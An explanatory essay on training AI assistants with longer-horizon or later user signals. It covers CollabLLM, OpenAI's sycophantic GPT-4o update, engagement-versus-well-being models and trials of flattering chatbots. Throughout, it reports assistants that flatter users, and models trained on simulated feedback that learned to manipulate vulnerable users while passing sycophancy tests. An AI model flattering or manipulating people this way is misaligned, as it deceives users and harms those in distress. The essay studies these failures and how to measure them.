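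The simulation is stronger evidence of what the training method can produce than of how often real assistants behave this way. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm and gave the model unusually clear notes about which users were vulnerable. Real cues would be fainter, though in follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model could also learn from subtle differences in a user's first message. Commercial developers also mix user ratings with other rewards, as Meta did. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten turns, expecting more manipulation, but training became too unstable to produce a clear increase.

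### Rewarding the whole conversation

A longer horizon within a conversation can also make an assistant more useful. Someone who asks for help with an article may be better served by a question about its audience than by an immediate draft, but a rater who sees only the next message will often prefer the draft. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each message for its effect on the rest of the conversation:

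$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the assistant's message at turn $j$, $h_j$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a possible continuation. Another language model, playing the user, produces several continuations, and the method averages the reward $R^*$ over them. To save computing time, each continuation runs for only a few turns. The reward for a conversation has three parts:

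$$R^* \approx S - \min(\lambda n,\, 1) + E$$

$S$ measures success at the task, such as whether the final code works. The middle term penalizes length, where $n$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the user has to read and write and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per token. $E$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the original model and with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions. The table shows results for the version trained with online DPO, which compares new answers that the model generates during training.

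| Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when editing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain in task performance of 18.5%. This is the mean of relative improvements of 5%, 18% and 32% over the better baseline. The 32% improvement is a rise from 12.5% to 16.5%, or about eight more maths problems solved in a set of 200.

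A separate comparison on document editing shows more clearly that looking ahead helped. Versions trained to look one to three turns ahead produced better documents in shorter conversations than versions trained on immediate rewards, including one whose reward had the same components but no simulated future. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The time saving is a good sign, because an assistant that merely drew people into longer chats would have taken more of their time.

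The reward could still lead to the problems that OpenAI and Meta found. On document editing, CollabLLM scored 46 points higher than the original model for interactivity but only 4.6 points higher for similarity. If the judge used in training scored conversations in a similar way, most of the model's extra reward on this task came from being engaging. The success score also rewarded the model for doing the task itself, but the researchers could calculate that score only because they already had the target document or the correct answer, and most personal advice has neither.

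The simulated future also ends with the conversation, while hindsight simulation continues until the customer has bought the television. A customer misled about 8K resolution would probably be just as pleased after five more turns, so rewarding a whole conversation helps with misunderstandings that surface during it but does little about later consequences.

### How long correction took after release

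OpenAI corrected the April update within a week of starting the rollout, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT weekly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

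The restored version also had problems. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a late-March update known internally as GG, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The company did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August, more than four months after GG.

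HH was so sycophantic that users complained immediately. GG's milder sycophancy was harder to notice, and the people it affected most were often the least likely to report a fault. In March, Altman had received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, and he asked colleagues to look into the emails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Their reporting can't show how many of these crises a less sycophantic model would have prevented.

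A large enough A/B test can detect a problem even when it affects few users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled that rate, a test with about 34,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level, assuming that the company could recognise the signs reliably. But in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for distress.

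After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add a test phase for volunteers. It also began to build sycophancy tests into its launch process, three years after Anthropic had developed one. These tests should catch a similar update, but they may not catch an assistant that flatters only certain people, since the manipulative models in Williams and colleagues' experiments often passed public sycophancy tests.

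A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, a measure by which the safer version looked worse.

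OpenAI had also kept GPT-4o available after its fans protested an earlier attempt to remove it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to retire the model on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Many of them objected again, complaining that the newer GPT-5.2 lacked GPT-4o's warmth, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with the old model.

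## Whether a later signal is closer to what is good for the user

GPT-4o's most loyal users returned daily and were sorry to lose it, but return visits and satisfaction are not enough to establish whether the model was good for them. A developer who trains on a later signal has to decide what that signal measures, and there are at least five possibilities.

Return visits record whether someone uses a service again. Later satisfaction is the rating they give after some time has passed. Regret is the wish to have chosen differently, so it depends on what the person knows about the alternatives. Goal attainment means doing what they set out to do. Well-being is the broadest of the five. *Position*, the 2026 paper that argues for training language models to promote it, defines it as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, as opposed to their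 mood at the time. Any two of these can come apart:

| Measures | A case in which they differ |
|---|---|
| Return visits and satisfaction | Someone opens an app every evening out of habit and rates it poorly. |
| Return visits and regret | A gambler regrets every night on a betting app and is back the next evening. |
| Return visits and goal attainment | A tenant stops using a legal assistant because the landlord has repaid the deposit. |
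| Return visits and well-being | A lonely person talks to a chatbot every day and sees friends less often. |
| Satisfaction and regret | A customer likes a new sofa but wishes they had saved the money. |
| Satisfaction and goal attainment | A learner enjoys months of language lessons and still can't order a meal. |
| Satisfaction and well-being | Someone remains pleased with advice to drop a critical friend, and grows lonelier. |
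| Regret and goal attainment | A manager gets the promotion she wanted and misses her old job. |
| Regret and well-being | A man still regrets turning down a job abroad, though he is thriving at home. |
| Goal attainment and well-being | A dieter reaches the target weight by a method that damages their health. |

Retention is the easiest signal to collect, because the company records it in its own logs and users don't have to answer questions. There is also a theoretical argument for using it.

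### A model of users who do more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model of users with inconsistent preferences. Its example is a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. The model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants.

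The user goes through a feed one item at a time. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and its interest survives each item with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of doing something else. With probability $p$, an item hooks system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. System 2 gets what it came for over $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and then stays for another $p/(1-p)$ items that it doesn't want. The expected value of a visit, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are therefore

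$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected value is negative. With $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, the results are:

| Moreishness, $p$ | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
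| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that increased its feed's moreishness would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. It could not predict this from session length alone, because a feed with no moreishness that held the user's interest for longer, with $q$ at about 0.947, would also produce 19 items per visit, and each visit would be worth 19.

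Return visits are a better signal in this model because system 2 makes the decision to return. But a return shows only that the user expects to gain something, and the user in the table comes back just as reliably for a visit worth 1 as for one worth 10. The number of people who return is more informative because people's alternatives differ in value. Suppose $W$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. At $p = 0$ everyone uses the app, but at $p = 0.9$ only the 55% with the least valuable alternatives do. Total viewing still rises slightly, from 10 to 10.5 items per original user, so a company would keep the change if it tracked total viewing but reject it if it tracked retention.

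This argument fails if system 2 doesn't control the decision to return. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who meet a platform's videos on other sites never make that decision, and a notification or a habit could bypass it too. The users in their model also have fixed tastes, so the model leaves out habits that form over time. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) similarly assumes that people visit more often when the content is more useful to them. Neither model is a test of whether real users behave this way.

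In the model, regret is how much longer people stay than they wanted to. A company could measure it by asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing their answers with the actual length of their visits. At a moreishness of $p = 0.9$, the difference is 9 items. Reducing it to zero would not always help, because moreish content can also be better content. If an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that $\bar v = 2 + p$, a visit is worth most at a moreishness of about 0.68. The user then sees about two unwanted items, but the visit is worth 14.7, compared with 10 when there are none.

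*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which the policy that maximises engagement differs from the one that maximises benefit to users. In this model, a method that takes benefit into account achieves much more of it with very little loss of engagement.

### What people use, want and value

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with its engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also wanted the posts this ranking chose. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten posts from each version of the feed for 806 users and asked the users about each post, in random order, without showing which feed it came from.

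Users wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political posts less (by 0.18). The algorithm's political posts also expressed much more anger (0.75), and its posts overall left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17).

The researchers then simulated a feed of the posts that each user said they wanted. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A signal can therefore match what people say they want and still do little for anyone else. Users gave their answers immediately, so the audit separates behaviour from stated wishes but doesn't test whether waiting makes either one a better signal.

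A much longer experiment compared behaviour with the price people put on a service. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld nearly all ads from a random group of users, starting when they sign up. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people from this group and from the ordinary user base in 13 countries in 2022. They offered each person a random sum, from \$5 to \$100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month, and acted on 2% of the choices to give people a reason to answer honestly.

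The median user with ads valued a month of Facebook at \$31.04, compared with \$31.95 for the median user without them. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −\$3.06 to \$1.25). The published version, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), covers 53,083 users and reaches the same conclusion. Yet people with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey than people without them. The researchers conclude that time spent is probably a poor measure of how ads affect users' welfare, and suggest that ads may have taken people to other sites.

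The data don't quite rule out the simpler explanation that value fell by the same percentage as time. A 9.4% fall from \$31.95 would be \$3.00, which is just inside the confidence interval. The survey also reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed anyone the ads had driven away. And people may put a high price on a service because they find it hard to give up, rather than because it does them good. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta during the study.

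### Following people who use AI assistants

The best direct evidence on flattery over time comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Over three weeks, the people with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

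After each conversation, people with the sycophantic version rated it as more helpful, felt better and had stronger intentions to follow its advice than people with either of the other versions. They also felt increasingly understood by it as the weeks went by. Other outcomes looked different:

| Outcome, sycophantic compared with neutral | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 higher |
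| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower (not significant) |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher (not significant) |

Emotional well-being did not differ detectably between the three versions. Ibrahim and colleagues note that other recent trials of similar length found the same. One of these, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), followed people through 20 daily sessions with assistants that sought or avoided a relationship with the user.

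The loss of social satisfaction was small, from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had preregistered that measure only as exploratory. The ratings of the assistant are more informative for a developer. People did not tire of flattery within three weeks, so a developer who waited that long to collect ratings would still have chosen the sycophantic version. But people rated each conversation as it ended, so the trial doesn't show how they would have judged the advice after acting on it.

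OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, time spent with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it from 1 to 5.

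People who chose to use the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end of the month (a regression coefficient of 0.03), less sociable (−0.05) and more dependent on the chatbot (0.10), after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused these differences. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to the chatbot more. Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups, but no group went without a chatbot, so the change could have come from the season.

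The random assignments are better evidence, and they show why it matters which aspect of well-being a developer chooses. At the same level of use, people assigned to personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). People with the expressive voice were less dependent than text users (−0.11), although they talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. These estimates hold usage constant, but the voice changed usage, so they don't give its total effect.

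*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice. Among those who kept using them, heavier use at the first survey predicted heavier use at the second (coefficient 0.51) but not well-being (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). Continued use was therefore not a direct guide to how people were doing, although the study links companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with people. The near-zero coefficient doesn't prove that use had no effect, since the comparison leaves out people who quit because the chatbots had helped or harmed them.

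People can also act on advice without benefiting from it. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people reported following an AI system's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *Position* cites the same experiment as evidence that participants' well-being did not improve.

### A proposal to train for well-being

*Position* asks developers to offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The paper doesn't ask developers to replace ordinary preference training, which it considers reasonable for coding or summarising.

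One example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes them. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may be true. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation, but no rating of a single answer would penalise it. The paper proposes three kinds of training signal that might:

- Developers could score each answer for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty or to see another person's side. This is the cheapest option, but somebody has to check that these scores predict real outcomes.
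- A model could predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and training could reward increases in that prediction. This is a surrogate combined with reward redistribution, and it still needs a definition of a good outcome.
- Developers could compare whole courses of conversation and prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity. This avoids assigning credit to single answers but requires outcomes collected over weeks or months.

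The outcomes would come from voluntary follow-up questions asked days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on the answers only after validating them. For whole studies, the paper suggests established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The paper is a proposal and includes no experiment showing that any of the three signals would produce a better assistant.

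### Objections and replies

Follow-up questions about someone's marriage or health are far more intrusive than a thumbs-up. *Position* accepts this but argues that collection should be minimal and voluntary, and that companies already optimise for engagement without checking how it affects people. The reply is fair, but making collection voluntary increases the risk that the people who answer differ from those who don't.

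A follow-up survey understates harm if harmed users are less likely to answer it. Suppose an assistant harms 100 of 1,000 users, and 20% of the harmed users answer, compared with 60% of the others. The developer receives 20 answers from harmed users and 540 from the rest, so the harm rate looks like 3.6% instead of 10%. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, about 16% of the people with an assistant did not complete every session, even though they were paid and offered a bonus for finishing. Dropout was similar across the versions, which makes the comparison between them more trustworthy. A commercial developer could pay a random sample of non-responders to answer, though some would still refuse.

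The rest of life also affects well-being far more than a chatbot does. A developer comparing two versions can deal with this by assigning users to them at random, provided the sample is large enough. To detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a trial needs about 390 people per group. For 0.02 standard deviations, it needs about 39,000. If well-being at the start has a correlation of 0.74 with well-being at the end, adjusting for it reduces the 39,000 to about 18,000, which a large company could manage. But randomly assigning versions can't show which of a user's conversations made the difference, so well-being is much easier to use for choosing between finished models than for rewarding individual answers.

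A developer who trains for well-being also has to decide what a good life involves, and may end up lecturing people. *Position* replies that users should choose the mode, see brief reasons when the assistant disagrees and be able to overrule it, but concedes that defaults and labels can still steer them. A harder problem is that the people who need an optional mode may not choose it. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles probably isn't enough. Still, 45% preferred a version that didn't flatter them, so some people would use an optional mode.

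The most difficult objection is that a system can change people's tastes and then earn their approval, as in the models of preference shift, and waiting longer gives it more time to do this. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest how this could happen with an assistant. People who used the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic version the gap was 0.13 points. If friends come to seem less understanding by comparison, a user may sincerely rate the assistant higher after a year because it has made their other relationships less satisfying.

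Judging the result by people's original goals would avoid this, but it would penalise changes for the better. Outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as hours of sleep, debts or an exam result, are harder to inflate, but they cover only part of what people care about, and somebody still has to choose which ones count.

### Which later signals have evidence behind them

Reaching a goal is the most direct evidence of benefit when the goal is the user's own and somebody can check the result. A tenant who wanted their deposit back and got it has benefited in the way they intended. The evidence that such successes increase overall well-being is much weaker, and many requests for personal advice have no goal that anyone could check.

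In a simulated shop, the model that left fewer buyers with regrets also led to better purchases. This supports using regret as a signal of what is good for the user, but the setting is narrow. The buyers learned whether the product met their needs, whereas people who regret a career or a relationship know much less about the alternative.

Later satisfaction is a plausible measure of whether personal advice helped, because people may well judge advice better after living with the consequences. But no evidence supports it, and the three-week trial shows that repeated ratings can keep favouring flattery. There is a good theoretical case for using return visits as a measure of benefit when people decide deliberately whether to come back, but little evidence for it when they return out of habit or attachment. For assistants, the GPT-4o update and the survey of companion users are both evidence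 against using return visits this way.

Well-being questionnaires come closest to measuring what is good for the user, but trials lasting a few weeks have not found a difference in scores between people using a flattering assistant and people using a neutral one. Either the difference takes longer to appear or it is too small for a trial of about 1,400 people to detect. A company with millions of users could find out by keeping random groups on different versions for a year, much as Facebook has kept a group of users without ads since 2013.
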